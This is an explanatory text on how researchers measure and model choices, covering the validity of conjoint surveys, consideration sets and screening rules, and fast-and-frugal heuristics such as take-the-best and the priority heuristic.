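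In the real votes, country of origin had by far the largest effect. Applicants from Turkey and Yugoslavia had rejection rates 15 to 19 percentage points higher than similar Dutch applicants. High education lowered the rate by about 3 points, and sex, age and years in the country made almost no difference. The best survey design showed two applicants side by side and asked people to accept or reject each one. Its estimates of 21 effects differed from the real ones by 2 points on average and by 9 at most.

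It was much less accurate about the level of support, predicting that 21% of the actual applicants would be rejected when the true figure was 37%. Its predictions correlated at 0.44 with the real rejection rates. Even weights fitted to the votes reached a correlation of only 0.58, so an additive model of the leaflet's attributes left about two-thirds of the variation unexplained.

The results also depended heavily on the survey's format and on who took it. When people read a short text about one applicant at a time, the format closest to the real leaflets, none of the effects of origin was statistically significant. Hainmueller and colleagues suspect that these people were less engaged, since 72% of them accepted every applicant, compared with 56% in the best design. A separate sample of students and staff at a Zurich university showed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslavian applicants, and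 its predictions correlated at only 0.13 with the real rejection rates. Depending on which of these surveys a researcher ran, they could have concluded that origin was decisive or that it hardly mattered.

More recent work is less encouraging about whether people do what they say. Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025), in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, asked Hungarian internet users how willing they would be to give researchers their social media data under various conditions. Nine months later they invited the same people to donate their data. Of the 769 they could follow, 62% consented and 21% donated, and the correlation between stated willingness and donation was 0.28. Attitudes were more closely linked to willingness, and demographic characteristics to actual donation. The test doesn't show whether the weights people gave to payment or platform carried over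 to their actual decisions, because everyone received much the same real offer.

Möller and Petzold's 2026 conference abstract, *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, reports that the results of such validation studies vary widely and proposes an explanation based on social norms and costs. Effort is one such cost, and it could explain part of the contrast between Switzerland and Hungary. A vote on a stranger's citizenship takes a moment, whereas the Hungarian donors had to download their data, upload it and fill in a 30-minute questionnaire.

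Accurate average effects are also fairly weak evidence that a researcher understands individual preferences. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) found that AI agents standing in for human respondents often reproduce broad average patterns, but reproduce individual choices and subgroup differences much less reliably.

### What the researcher decides in advance

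People can't weigh an attribute the researcher leaves out, and Bansak and colleagues note that conjoint studies in political science and public policy rarely use more than ten attributes. If people look at about five of eleven listed attributes, that is only weak evidence of how many they would consider when buying a house or choosing a job. The wording of the levels matters too. The Ethiopian health workers appeared to prefer a salary 20% below average to an average one, and Arora and colleagues suspect they misread the options.

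Conjoint designs also make attributes vary independently, which they seldom do in life. In a shop where the $400 phone always has a one-day battery and the $600 phone a two-day battery, the part-worths from the earlier example put the cheaper phone ahead by 1.71 − 1.17 = 0.54. A model that gives price a part-worth of 0.54 and ignores the battery would predict that shop's sales equally well. One attribute is therefore enough to explain the sales records, even though a conjoint study of the same buyers finds two. The one-attribute model fails when the shop starts selling a $400 phone with a two-day battery.

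Random combinations also have a drawback, because many are rare or absent in reality. *Introducing the visual conjoint with an application to candidate evaluation* argues that standard candidate profiles correspond to only a few things that voters encounter. It also cites work arguing that conjoint results are less valid when the researcher makes all attribute levels equally common instead of matching their real frequencies.

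Finally, most designs leave out interactions. Suppose a buyer gives a good camera a part-worth of 2 if the battery lasts two days and 0 if it lasts one. Fitting an additive model to a balanced set of phones would give a part-worth of roughly 1 in both cases. Arora and colleagues built their design for main effects only, which kept the number of part-worths at nine. Letting every pair of attributes interact would have added 33 part-worths.

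Interactions are also hard to detect when researchers look for them. An interaction is the difference between two effects, each estimated from about half the data, so its standard error is about twice that of a main effect. Detecting an interaction half as large as a main effect therefore takes about 16 times as many answers. In the phone example, the model and the data differ by three choices per hundred, which could easily be chance, so a real departure from additivity of that size would probably go unnoticed.

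*Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025) raises the same concern about statistical power for context effects. In a conjoint study, these appear as interactions between the attributes and something outside the profiles, such as the wording of the question. A study can detect an effect of wording only if it varies the wording, and even then it may be too small to do so.

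## Consideration sets: screening out most options first

A typical conjoint question offers two or three options, but in March 2009 Best Buy's website listed 181 flat-panel televisions. Shoppers facing a list that long usually cut it down to a few options and compare only those. Marketing researchers call this process consider-then-choose, and call the few options the shopper's consideration set. *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets* (Hauser and Wernerfelt, 1990) collects estimates of the set's size for dozens of product categories, in markets with between 6 and 47 brands. In one large database, the average shopper seriously considered 2.2 brands of air freshener, 4.0 of coffee and 6.9 of beer.

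The measured size of a consideration set depends partly on what researchers count. Two studies that counted the brands people bought over a year or two found about three for beer, whereas a Canadian study of the brands people considered found seven.

### Why people screen

Hauser and Wernerfelt explain consideration sets as a trade-off between the benefit of having more options and the cost of thinking about them. Suppose someone regularly buys wine. How much they would enjoy each wine varies with the food, the guests and the weather, and each time they pick the best of the wines they consider. Adding another wine to a set of n is worthwhile if

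E[max(u₁, …, uₙ₊₁)] − E[max(u₁, …, uₙ)] > d

where E means the expected value, each u is the utility of one wine on a given occasion, and d is the cost of thinking about one more wine every time.

The left-hand side shrinks quickly with each added wine. If the utilities are independent and follow the same bell curve, a second wine raises the expected utility of the best one by 0.56 standard deviations, a third by 0.28, a fourth by 0.18 and a fifth by 0.13. With a cost of 0.15 standard deviations, the person considers four wines. If the cost falls to 0.05, they consider ten, although their tastes haven't changed.

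This account depends on the variation between occasions, because without it the person would find the best wine once and never consider another. The variation also explains why someone might keep retsina, a Greek wine that tastes of resin, in their set. They rarely drink it, but it is the best choice when they serve Greek food.

The model fits data on how many brands people consider. Hauser and Wernerfelt assumed that thinking costs follow a lognormal distribution across people. They predicted, for example, that 34% of people would consider three deodorants, and 32% did. Statistical tests didn't reject the model in any of four product categories. This is fairly weak support, because Hauser and Wernerfelt estimated the average and spread of the costs from the same data and never measured them directly. They also say the model failed the test in some larger samples.

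Screening saves effort, but it can discard the best option. If someone picked six cars at random from 350, the best of the six would on average be 1.3 standard deviations better than the typical car, while the best of all 350 would be 2.9 standard deviations better. Hauser and colleagues argue that people lose much less than this in practice, because features tend to go together. Cars with large engines usually have good leg room and boot space, so a buyer who screens on one of these features usually gets the others. *Consideration-set heuristics* (Hauser, 2014) concludes that screening by simple rules is rational when there are many products or many features to evaluate.

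### How much the consideration set explains

A widely quoted estimate is that someone's consideration set explains about 80% of the uncertainty about what they will choose. It comes from John Hauser's 1978 paper *Testing the Accuracy, Usefulness, and Significance of Probabilistic Choice Models*, which judges a model by how much of this uncertainty it removes. The paper measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely.

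Suppose a shop sells 32 deodorants and a shopper is equally likely to buy any of them. Specifying the choice takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits. Learning that the shopper considers only four of them leaves log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty, so the consideration set removes 3 bits. If a logit model of the shopper's preferences among those four removes another 0.85 bits, the consideration set accounts for 3/3.85 = 78% of the total reduction in uncertainty.

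Hauser and Wernerfelt report that the actual split in the 1978 study was also 78% for consideration sets and 22% for a logit model based on people's comparisons of pairs of brands. So the 78% is a share of the uncertainty that can be explained, though people often misquote it as a share of all uncertainty. In the deodorant example, the consideration set removes only 60% of the total, and 1.15 bits remain unexplained.

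The split also credits the consideration set with everything that the set and the logit model could both explain. People leave out brands they dislike, so a consideration set reveals a good deal about their preferences. A logit model applied to all 32 deodorants might have removed much of the same uncertainty. The 78% therefore doesn't mean that preferences account for only 22% of what can be explained.

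### Four kinds of screening rule

Researchers have proposed several rules that people might use to form their consideration sets. The table applies four of them to eight phones, one for each possible combination of having or lacking a low price, long battery life and a good camera.

| Rule | The buyer considers a phone if it has | Example | Phones that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | every feature on a list | Low price and long battery life | 2 |
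| Disjunctive | at least one feature on a list | Low price or a good camera | 6 |
| Subset conjunctive | at least a certain number of features on a list | Any two of the three | 4 |
| Disjunctions of conjunctions | every feature on at least one of several lists | Low price and long battery life, or a good camera and long battery life | 3 |

Disjunctions of conjunctions include the other rules as special cases. For example, "any two of the three" is the same as three lists of two features each. You also can't tell from a consideration set in what order the buyer checked the features. A buyer who drops the expensive phones first and then those with short battery life keeps the same two phones as one who checks both features at once.

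An additive score with a cut-off can reproduce all four rules in the table, even though they are meant to be non-compensatory, much as the part-worths 4, 2 and 1 reproduced a lexicographic ranking. For the conjunctive rule, a low price and long battery life can count one point each, with a cut-off of two. For the last rule, long battery life can count two points and the other features one each, with a cut-off of three.

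But some disjunctions of conjunctions have no additive equivalent. Hauser and colleagues give the example of a buyer who considers hybrid cars that seat five and sporty cars that handle well. In an additive model, both kinds of car must reach the cut-off, so the part-worths of the four features must add up to at least twice the cut-off. A sporty hybrid with neither of the other two features must fall below the cut-off, and so must a car that has only five seats and good handling. Together, these two cars also have all four features, so the same part-worths must add up to less than twice the cut-off, which contradicts the first requirement.

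### The GPS experiment

People describe rules like this. In a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), respondents sorted 100 car profiles by whether they would consider them, and talked through their decisions for the second 50. Of the respondents, 87% took less than eight seconds per car. Independent judges watched the recordings and concluded that 76% used a cognitively simple rule.

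The most detailed test of such rules is an experiment on handheld GPS devices in *Disjunctions of Conjunctions, Cognitive Simplicity, and Consideration Sets* (Hauser, Toubia and others, 2010). People saw 32 devices that varied on 16 features, such as brand, battery life and whether the display was in colour, and marked the ones they would consider. They then did an unrelated task to clear their memory and judged a second set of 32. The researchers fitted each model to the first set of judgments and tested its predictions on the second.

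To find each person's rule, the researchers searched for patterns, which are lists of features that a device must have or lack. With 16 yes/no features, there are 32 patterns that use one feature, 512 that use up to two, 4,992 that use up to three, and 34,112 that use up to four. With no limit, there are about 43 million.

These numbers are large compared with 32 answers per person. By the formula for people who never make mistakes, a learner needs 65 examples to pick out one of the 32 shortest patterns with 10% error and 95% confidence, and 135 to pick out one of the 34,112. Many long patterns will fit a person's first 32 answers by luck and then fail on the next 32. So the researchers restricted the search to cognitively simple rules, those made of a few short patterns, which improved the predictions.

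| Method | Correct predictions | Errors per 32 devices |
|---|---|---|
| Best simple-rule method | 82.2% | 5.7 |
| Best additive model | 80.6% | 6.2 |
| Predicting that nobody considers anything | 77.5% | 7.2 |

The crude prediction in the last row does well because people considered only about seven of the 32 devices. Compared with that prediction, the best simple-rule method made 1.5 fewer errors and the additive model made one fewer, so simple rules beat the additive model by about half a device in 32.

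A single pattern was enough for all but 7.1% of respondents, and an additive score with a cut-off can reproduce any single pattern exactly. So the simple-rule method probably did better mainly because it was built on the assumption that most of the 16 features didn't matter, while the additive model had to estimate a part-worth for each.

Hauser and colleagues add that the experiment covered only one type of product, in a setting chosen to favour non-compensatory rules. People also ended up with larger consideration sets when they marked the devices they rejected than when they marked the ones they would consider, although their rules didn't vary much between the two tasks.

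### Screening in other product categories

The same review lists results for other products.

| Product | Share of people using screening or other non-compensatory rules | Fit compared with an additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 92% | Better |
| Air conditioners | 89% | Not reported |
| Cars (1995 study) | 86% | Not reported |
| Mobile phones | 78%, mixed with compensatory rules | Equal |
| Computers | 58% | Equal |
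| Smartphones | 56% | Equal |
| Batteries | Not reported | Equal |

Screening and similar rules are clearly common, but the percentages aren't comparable because some come from watching people or listening to them as they decide, and others from checking which model best fits their answers. Of the 12 studies in the review that compared model fit, seven found no real difference between non-compensatory rules and an additive or logit model. Two of the other five reported only a better fit to the data used for estimation, which is weak evidence because a more flexible model usually fits such data better. Non-compensatory rules usually predicted better than additive models whose weights were capped to force trade-offs. Unrestricted additive models are hard to outperform because large part-worths can act as a screen.

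The highest figure in the table comes from *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules* (Gilbride and Allenby, 2004). Respondents chose one or none of six cameras, which varied on seven features with 23 levels in total. The researchers didn't know which cameras people had considered. They fitted a model in which people first screen out some cameras and then trade off the features of the rest, and inferred both stages from the final choices. According to this model, 92% of respondents probably used a non-compensatory screen. The figure therefore depends on the model's assumptions in a way that the GPS results, which are based on people's own lists, do not.

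In *Estimating Heterogeneous EBA and Economic Screening Rule Choice Models*, Gilbride and Allenby also examined why people screen. One of their models assumes that people have an economic reason to screen on some attributes and not others, and that they then weigh all the attributes of the remaining options. This model did better than elimination by aspects, in which people drop options on one attribute after another until one is left. But it did only about as well as an ordinary conjunctive screen, so the data couldn't confirm the economic reason.

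People also used the conjunctive rule most often in *Which decision heuristics are used in consideration set formation?* (Laroche, Kim and Matsui, 2003), which compared five rules for beer brands and fast-food outlets.

Researchers can also ask people how they screen. In the mobile phone study, people wrote an e-mail to a friend who would buy a phone on their behalf. One respondent in Hong Kong set a maximum price, ruled out pink phones and wanted a camera of at least one megapixel, but also asked for a large screen without giving a minimum size. Rules taken from such e-mails predicted which of 32 phones people would consider three weeks later about as well as models fitted to their answers did.

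People don't always keep to their stated limits. Hauser and colleagues note that respondents in older conjoint surveys called some feature levels unacceptable, then happily chose products with those levels. At least some reported cut-offs are probably strong preferences that a product's other features can outweigh.

### Garmin or Magellan

Even if the two kinds of model predict about equally well, a company's choice between them can matter, as it did in the GPS experiment. Of the two brands tested, Garmin and Magellan, Magellan had the higher average part-worth, so an additive model predicted that a device would gain market share if it switched from Garmin to Magellan. In the screening model, brand made no difference to 88% of respondents. The other 12% screened on it, and 82% of them wanted a Garmin. This model therefore predicted that the switch would reduce market share, because the device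 would lose the 9.8% of respondents who considered only Garmin and gain the 2.2% who considered only Magellan.

An average part-worth can favour one brand even when most of the people who care strongly about brand favour the other. In a made-up example, 88 people in 100 have an estimated part-worth of 0.2 in favour of Magellan, ten have one of 1.5 in favour of Garmin, and two have one of 1.5 in favour of Magellan. The average favours Magellan by 0.06, but brand rarely decides what the 88 choose, and ten of the other 12 favour Garmin.

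The two models also made different predictions about an extra-bright display, the most important feature by its part-worths. The additive model predicted that adding one and charging $50 more would raise market share by 11%. The screening model predicted only 2%, because people who insisted on a bright display also tended to rule out expensive devices.

An additive model could have captured the brand screening by giving 12% of people a very large part-worth for brand, but such part-worths are hard to estimate from a few dozen answers. Bremer, Heitmann and Schreiner say in *When and how to infer heuristic consideration set rules of consumers* (2017) that individual estimates from hierarchical Bayes cannot fully account for every screening rule people use.

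The main reason to trust the screening model's recommendation is that the model predicted the second set of devices slightly better. These results don't prove that the recommendation was right, but a company that looked only at overall accuracy would have seen two nearly equivalent models and would not have known that they led to opposite conclusions about whether to change brand.

### What consideration sets can represent

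Recent theory asks how much of people's choices screening can explain without any further stage. Akchen and Mitrofanov (2023), in *Consider or Choose?*, studied a model in which each shopper has a consideration set and picks at random from whichever of its members are on sale. If λ(C) is the share of shoppers with consideration set C, and S is the set of products on sale, the share who buy product j is

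P(j from S) = Σ λ(C) / |C ∩ S|

where the sum runs over all consideration sets that include j, and |C ∩ S| is the number of considered products on sale.

Suppose 40% of shoppers consider phones A and B, 30% consider B and C, and 30% consider only A. The table shows the percentage of shoppers who buy each phone.

| Phones on sale | A | B | C | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | – | – | 30 |
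| B | – | 70 | – | 30 |
| A and B | 50 | 50 | – | 0 |
| A, B and C | 50 | 35 | 15 | 0 |

Adding phone C changes the odds between A and B from 50:50 to 50:35, which cannot happen under the standard logit model. The table also shows how to recover consideration sets from sales. A and B each attract 70% of shoppers when offered alone and 100% when offered together, so 70 + 70 − 100 = 40% must consider both. Akchen and Mitrofanov proved that, in general, only one distribution of consideration sets fits the exact market shares for every possible selection of products. If shoppers are instead modeled as having full rankings, different mixtures of rankings can produce identical sales once there are four or more products.

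The model's main limitation is that adding either of two products must lower the other's share by the same amount. In the table, adding either phone lowers the other's share by 20 percentage points, because the two split the shoppers who consider both. If everyone considered both phones and preferred A, adding A would eliminate B's sales, but adding B wouldn't reduce A's. The model can't represent this case because it doesn't include preferences within the consideration set.

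The limitation mattered little for groceries. Akchen and Mitrofanov fitted the model to two weeks of American supermarket sales in 15 categories and predicted market shares for the next two weeks. The average error was 16.6% of the actual share, compared with 18.6% for a standard logit model and 16.7% for a model with full rankings. A far more flexible model, which doesn't assume that shoppers maximise utility, had the lowest error, at 14.6%.

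The estimated consideration sets contained between 1.3 and 2.8 products on average. Akchen and Mitrofanov regard this as consistent with earlier findings, but their estimates are lower than Hauser and Wernerfelt's for coffee (1.9 against 4.0) and frozen dinners (1.3 against 3.3). Part of the gap probably comes from the model's assumption of random choice. In this model, a shopper who considers four coffees but nearly always buys the same one looks like someone who considers only that one.

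Sales alone can't show whether shoppers screened a product out or considered it and preferred another. The consideration-set model is a special case of the model with full rankings. For example, a group that considers A and B and picks at random produces the same sales as a group in which half rank A first and half rank B first. *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) points out that if attention can vary without restriction, it can explain every possible pattern of choice, whatever people prefer. If half of shoppers buy A and half buy B, perhaps half noticed only A and half noticed only B. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) adds that the usual way of inferring preferences from choices fails when attention is limited, since a shopper who doesn't buy a product may never have considered it.

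Researchers can make progress by making restrictive assumptions about how attention works. In simulations with one such assumption, *Revealed Attentional Interference* could rule out many wrong preference orders even with limited data. Researchers can also ask people which options they considered, as in the GPS experiment, which gives evidence about screening that doesn't depend on a theory of attention.

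## Fast-and-frugal heuristics: deciding on one reason

Someone who has narrowed a long list to two options may choose between them for a single reason. Psychologists have studied such decisions mainly through a rule called take-the-best, one of the fast-and-frugal heuristics. These are simple rules that need little calculation and ignore much of the available information. In many tests, take-the-best gives the right answer about as often as methods that weigh all of it. That doesn't show that people use the rule, and experiments on how people decide support it less strongly.

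### Take-the-best with two cities

*Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) studied how to judge which of two German cities has more inhabitants. A person who doesn't know can rely on cues, attributes that help predict the answer, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. A cue's validity is the share of pairs it gets right, counting only pairs in which the two cities differ on that cue. The football cue has a validity of 87%.

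If the person has heard of only one of the cities, take-the-best picks that one. If they know both, it works as follows:

1. Search: look at the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stopping: stop at the first cue on which the two cities differ.
3. Decision: choose the city that this cue favours, or guess if no cue separates them.

The table applies it to two invented cities, using validities from the German data.

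| Cue | Validity | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has hosted an exposition | 91% | No | No |
| Top-league football team | 87% | Yes | No |
| On the intercity train line | 78% | No | Yes |
| State capital | 77% | No | Yes |
| University | 71% | No | Yes |

Neither city has hosted an exposition, so take-the-best moves on to the football cue, which favours A, and picks A. Because it is a lexicographic rule, it stops there and never reaches the three cues that favour B. An equal-weight rule, which counts the cues in favour of each city, picks B by three to one.

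### The 1996 competition

Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people with different amounts of knowledge about the 83 largest German cities and tested each on all 3,403 pairs of cities. Averaged over all levels of knowledge, take-the-best was right 65.8% of the time. Multiple regression, which gives each cue the weight that best fits the data, was right 65.7% of the time, and counting the cues in favour was right 65.6% of the time. Take-the-best looked up an average of 5.9 pieces of information per pair, out of a possible 20.

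Two other weighted models scored only about 62%. They sometimes chose a city the simulated person had never heard of over one the person knew, which is usually a mistake. In a pilot study with 26 Chicago students, recognised cities were larger than unrecognised ones in about 80% of comparisons. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein made both models always choose a recognised city over an unrecognised one, the gap in scores disappeared.

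The competition is weak evidence for take-the-best in particular, because a version that looked at the cues in random order still scored 64.7%. It also didn't test how well each method learns, because regression's weights came from the populations of the same cities it was tested on, and take-the-best used the true order of the cues' validities.

### Twenty datasets

In 1999 Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the methods on new cases from 20 datasets, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. They split each dataset in half 1,000 times, fitted every method to one half and tested its predictions on pairs from the other.

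One competitor was the equal-weight model that the psychologist Robyn Dawes had championed in the 1970s. It uses only the direction of each cue, such as whether a higher value points to more dropouts or fewer. Dawes had found that equal weights predict almost as well as regression and sometimes better. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall in *Homo Heuristicus* that distinguished listeners at conferences told Dawes this was impossible.

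The table gives the average share of correct answers. The figures for new cases come from *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information*, by Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig. The two exact figures for fit come from *Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group’s Simple Heuristics*, Collins's review of the original book.

| Method | Fit to known cases | Accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|---|
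| Take-the-best, yes/no cues | 75% | 71% |
| Equal weights, yes/no cues | Below 77% | 69% |
| Regression, yes/no cues | 77% | 68% |
| Cues in random order, yes/no cues | Not reported | 65% |
| Take-the-best, numerical cues | Not reported | 76% |
| Regression, numerical cues | Not reported | 76% |

Regression fitted the known cases best, but its accuracy fell by nine percentage points on new ones, while take-the-best's fell by four. On new cases, take-the-best led regression by three points when the researchers had reduced numerical cues, such as a school's average writing score, to "high" or "low", but the two methods tied when given the original numbers. Even a tie is impressive, because take-the-best uses so little information. With yes/no cues, it looked at 2.4 cues on average, against 7.7 for the other two methods.

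Take-the-best didn't beat every complex method, though. Collins notes that Bayesian networks, which model how the cues depend on each other, did three points better. The datasets were also small. Only two had more than 100 objects, and many had between 10 and 30.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues then tested even smaller samples. In 19 of the datasets, take-the-best with numerical cues reached 74% accuracy after learning from just seven objects. So few objects rarely reveal the right order of the cues, but the order mattered little (the correlation between accuracy and how close the learned order was to the true one was below 0.2). This helps, because the best order is hard to compute from inconsistent data. Getting the cues' directions right mattered much more, and even two objects gave the correct direction about 60% of the time.

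### Why ignoring cues can improve predictions

The usual explanation divides a method's expected squared error into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise that no method can remove

Bias is the gap between a method's average prediction and the truth. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to the next. Suppose the true weight of a cue is 1, and each observation measures it with a standard deviation of 2. The average of n observations has no bias and a variance of 4/n. A rule that always sets the weight at 0.5 has a squared bias of 0.25 and no variance. With ten observations, the average has an expected squared error of 0.4, so the fixed weight is better. The two are equal at 16 observations, and at 100 the average's error is 0.04.

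Regression has to estimate a weight for every cue while allowing for the correlations among cues, so its estimates vary a lot from one small sample to another. Take-the-best estimates only the direction of each cue and the order in which to check them. In one of the 20 datasets, on house prices, take-the-best beat regression after 20 training comparisons but lost to it after 100.

In many datasets, the bias is not large enough to cancel the benefit of low variance, partly because the cues have very unequal weights. With weights as unequal as 4, 2 and 1, take-the-best always gives the same answers as the weighted sum. *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics* (Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer, 2022) describes two other conditions under which the answers must agree. In the first, one option is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. In the second, one option is never behind in a running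 count of favourable cues, taken in order of importance, and is ahead at some point. Suppose price matters most, then battery, then camera. A cheap phone with a good camera meets the second condition against a phone whose only advantage is its battery, because their running counts are 1, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 1. In the median of Şimşek's 51 datasets, at least one of the three conditions held for 90% of pairs.

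**Correlated cues** also favour take-the-best, as the two invented cities illustrate. With a validity of 87%, football alone gives odds of 6.7 to 1 that A is larger. If the three cues for B are independent, their odds multiply to about 29 to 1, and B is larger with a probability of 81%. But big cities tend to have trains, government offices and universities together. If the three cues overlap so much that they add up to no more evidence than the train alone, they give odds of only 3.5 to 1 for B. A is then larger with a probability of 65%, and take-the-best picks the more likely city using football alone.

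### Heuristics as extreme assumptions

Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that a mind can become more accurate by ignoring information, even if using it would take no effort. Parpart, Jones and Love dispute this in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*. They treat heuristics as a special case of Bayesian inference, in which a learner starts with a belief about which weights are likely (a prior) and revises it as data come in.

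They begin with ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

sum of squared prediction errors + θ × sum of squared weights

With θ = 0 this is ordinary regression. A larger θ means a stronger prior belief that the weights are close to zero. Parpart and colleagues also assume that the learner knows each cue's direction. They prove that as the prior becomes infinitely strong, all the weights shrink toward zero but their ratios approach one. Only the ratios affect which option the learner chooses, so in the limit the learner counts cues, as in Dawes's model.

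In a second model, the prior shrinks only the corrections for overlap between cues. An infinitely strong prior removes these corrections entirely, so each cue's weight is 2v − 1, where v is the cue's own validity. The football cue gets a weight of 0.74 and the train cue 0.56. If the learner then decides by the single strongest cue that separates the options, the result is take-the-best.

In each of the 20 datasets, the best predictions came from a prior of moderate strength, between ordinary regression and the heuristics. The single-weight example suggests why. With 16 observations, their average and the fixed value of 0.5 both have an expected error of 0.25, but a value halfway between them has an expected error of only 0.125.

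This is good evidence that ignoring cues doesn't help in itself, and that the heuristics do well because their built-in assumptions are roughly true of these datasets. It is less clear whether a learner could do better in practice. Parpart and colleagues plotted accuracy on the test pairs for each strength of prior and found that a better strength existed, but a learner would have to find it without seeing those pairs. Parpart and colleagues also leave open whether the brain could carry out the intermediate calculations.

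### How often people use take-the-best

None of these simulations involved people making decisions. Bröder (2000), in *Assessing the empirical validity of the "Take-The-Best" heuristic*, tested the rule with a stock-market game. People predicted which of two invented companies would have the more profitable shares, and could first buy up to four facts, such as whether a company was well established. Newell and Shanks, in *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?*, report that Bröder classified 65% of people as using take-the-best when facts were expensive, compared with about 15% when facts were cheap or free.

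Even the higher figure came from a setting that favoured the rule. Bröder told people the validities and made them buy the facts in order of validity. Newell and Shanks let people buy facts in any order, at a penny each, and recorded whether they kept buying after finding a fact that distinguished the companies.

In their first experiment, 16 people had to learn the validities from 60 practice trials. Only one of them then behaved entirely as take-the-best predicts. People bought unnecessary facts on 15% of trials when a correct answer earned 5p, and on 64% when it earned 10p. The test was unfavourable to take-the-best in one respect, because the validities ranged only from 69% to 80% and were difficult to rank.

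The second experiment removed this difficulty by telling 12 people the order of usefulness. Eight of them searched in the right order and rated the facts correctly afterwards, but four of these eight still bought unnecessary facts on at least 31% of trials. By this strict standard, eight of the 12 departed from take-the-best. Newell and Shanks describe about half the group as consistent with it, which fits what people said about their strategies. The people who used it earned £4.60 on average, compared with £3.56 for the others. Some of the others said they didn't trust one fact alone because the best-looking share sometimes lost.

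Bröder and Newell (2008), in *Challenging some common beliefs*, reviewed the later experiments. Across 11 conditions in which the task was new to people, a larger share used take-the-best when it paid better relative to a weighted sum (correlation 0.83). So people respond to the situation, though a sizeable minority used the less profitable strategy in every condition. In another experiment, 38% kept paying for a useless fact. Bröder and Newell conclude that people tend to start by gathering plenty of information and have to learn that they can ignore some of it.

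One possible defence of take-the-best is that it is a theory of how people search their memory, while these experiments presented the facts on a screen. But Bröder and Newell also describe a study of decisions from memory, in which people had heard of only one of the two options. According to the theory, recognition alone should have determined their choices, yet other knowledge affected the decisions of half the participants.

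The results also fit a theory with a single strategy, in which people gather evidence until they feel sure enough and vary in how sure they need to be. Someone who needs little evidence would stop at the first useful cue and appear to be using take-the-best. Bröder and Newell say the data can't yet distinguish this theory from one in which people switch between strategies.

### From right answers to preferences

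All these tasks have right answers, such as which city is larger or which share earns more. A phone buyer who puts price first is not right or wrong in this sense, so the order of attributes can't be derived from their validity. The 20 datasets therefore can't show that lexicographic preferences are common or sensible.

Predicting the buyer's next choice does have a right answer, so bias and variance matter for anyone trying to learn the buyer's preferences. With only a few choices to learn from, a simple model may predict better than a complex one even if the buyer weighs many attributes. Its success would then partly reflect the small sample.

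The best-known attempt to apply one-reason decisions to preferences is the priority heuristic, which Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig proposed in 2006 for choices between gambles. For gambles in which people can only win, it has three steps:

1. Compare the smallest payoffs. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest payoff on offer, choose the gamble with the higher one.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the smallest payoff. If they differ by at least ten percentage points, choose the gamble with the lower chance.
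3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the higher top payoff.

Suppose the choice is between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000. The smallest payoffs are $3,000 and nothing, which differ by more than $400, so the rule picks the sure amount. Now suppose the choice is between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. The smallest payoff is zero in both gambles, and the chances of getting nothing differ by only five percentage points, so the rule picks the gamble with the $4,000 prize.

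Most people made the corresponding choices in a 1979 study by Kahneman and Tversky, and standard expected utility theory can't explain them. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice requires u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). The second requires 0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000), which is the reverse. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that the priority heuristic, which has no adjustable parameters, implies this and other major violations of the theory.

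Brandstätter and colleagues reported that the rule predicted the majority's choice in 87% of 260 problems. But a rule can predict what most people choose without describing how any of them decide. The rule also gives absurd answers when one gamble is far better. For example, it selects $11 for sure over a 99% chance of $100, because the smallest payoffs differ by more than $10. Brandstätter and colleagues therefore limit it to gambles with fairly similar expected values.

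Critics tested the rule on gambles where it and its rivals predict different choices. Glöckner and Betsch found in 2008 that a theory in which people weigh payoffs by their probabilities predicted individual choices better than the rule did. In the same year, Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen tracked which information people looked at. People often went back and forth between a payoff and its probability, as they would if they were combining the two, and they did this more than the rule predicts.

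The rule also predicts that people's choices will form cycles. Suppose one gamble offers a 30% chance of $60, a second offers a 36% chance of $55, and a third offers a 42% chance of $50, each with nothing otherwise. The rule picks the first over the second and the second over the third, because the chances in each pair differ by only six percentage points and it then goes by the higher prize. But it picks the third over the first, because their chances differ by 12 points. When Birnbaum and Gutierrez tested gambles of this kind in 2007, very few people consistently chose in cycles. The priority heuristic therefore summarizes some majority choices compactly, but it probably doesn't describe how most people choose between gambles.

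### When the environment changes

Researchers call a heuristic ecologically rational if it suits the environment in which a person uses it, though the same heuristic may do badly elsewhere. According to *Fast and frugal forecasting* (Goldstein and Gigerenzer, 2009), take-the-best does relatively well when cue validities differ widely, cues overlap and data are scarce, while equal weights do relatively well when validities are similar and cues overlap little. *Evaluating the coherence of Take-the-best in structured environments* (Lee and Zhang, 2012) adds that take-the-best relies on cues found early being good predictors of cues found later.

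The same holds for preferences, at least in simulations. *On heuristic and linear models of judgment* (Hogarth and Karelaia, 2006) describes a simulation with 21 options and six attributes. When the attributes had unequal weights, looking at a single attribute was enough to obtain at least 90% of the total utility. When good features tended to go together, it made little difference whether the weights were equal. But when an advantage on one attribute tended to come with a disadvantage on another, an equal-weight rule did better the more attributes it used.

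The loss can be large for particular decisions. With heavily overlapping cues, take-the-best was right about pairs like the two invented cities 65% of the time. If trains, state government and universities were instead distributed independently of each other, and each cue was still right as often as before, take-the-best would still pick the city with the football team but would be right only 19% of the time. Checking each cue's validity separately would not reveal the difference.

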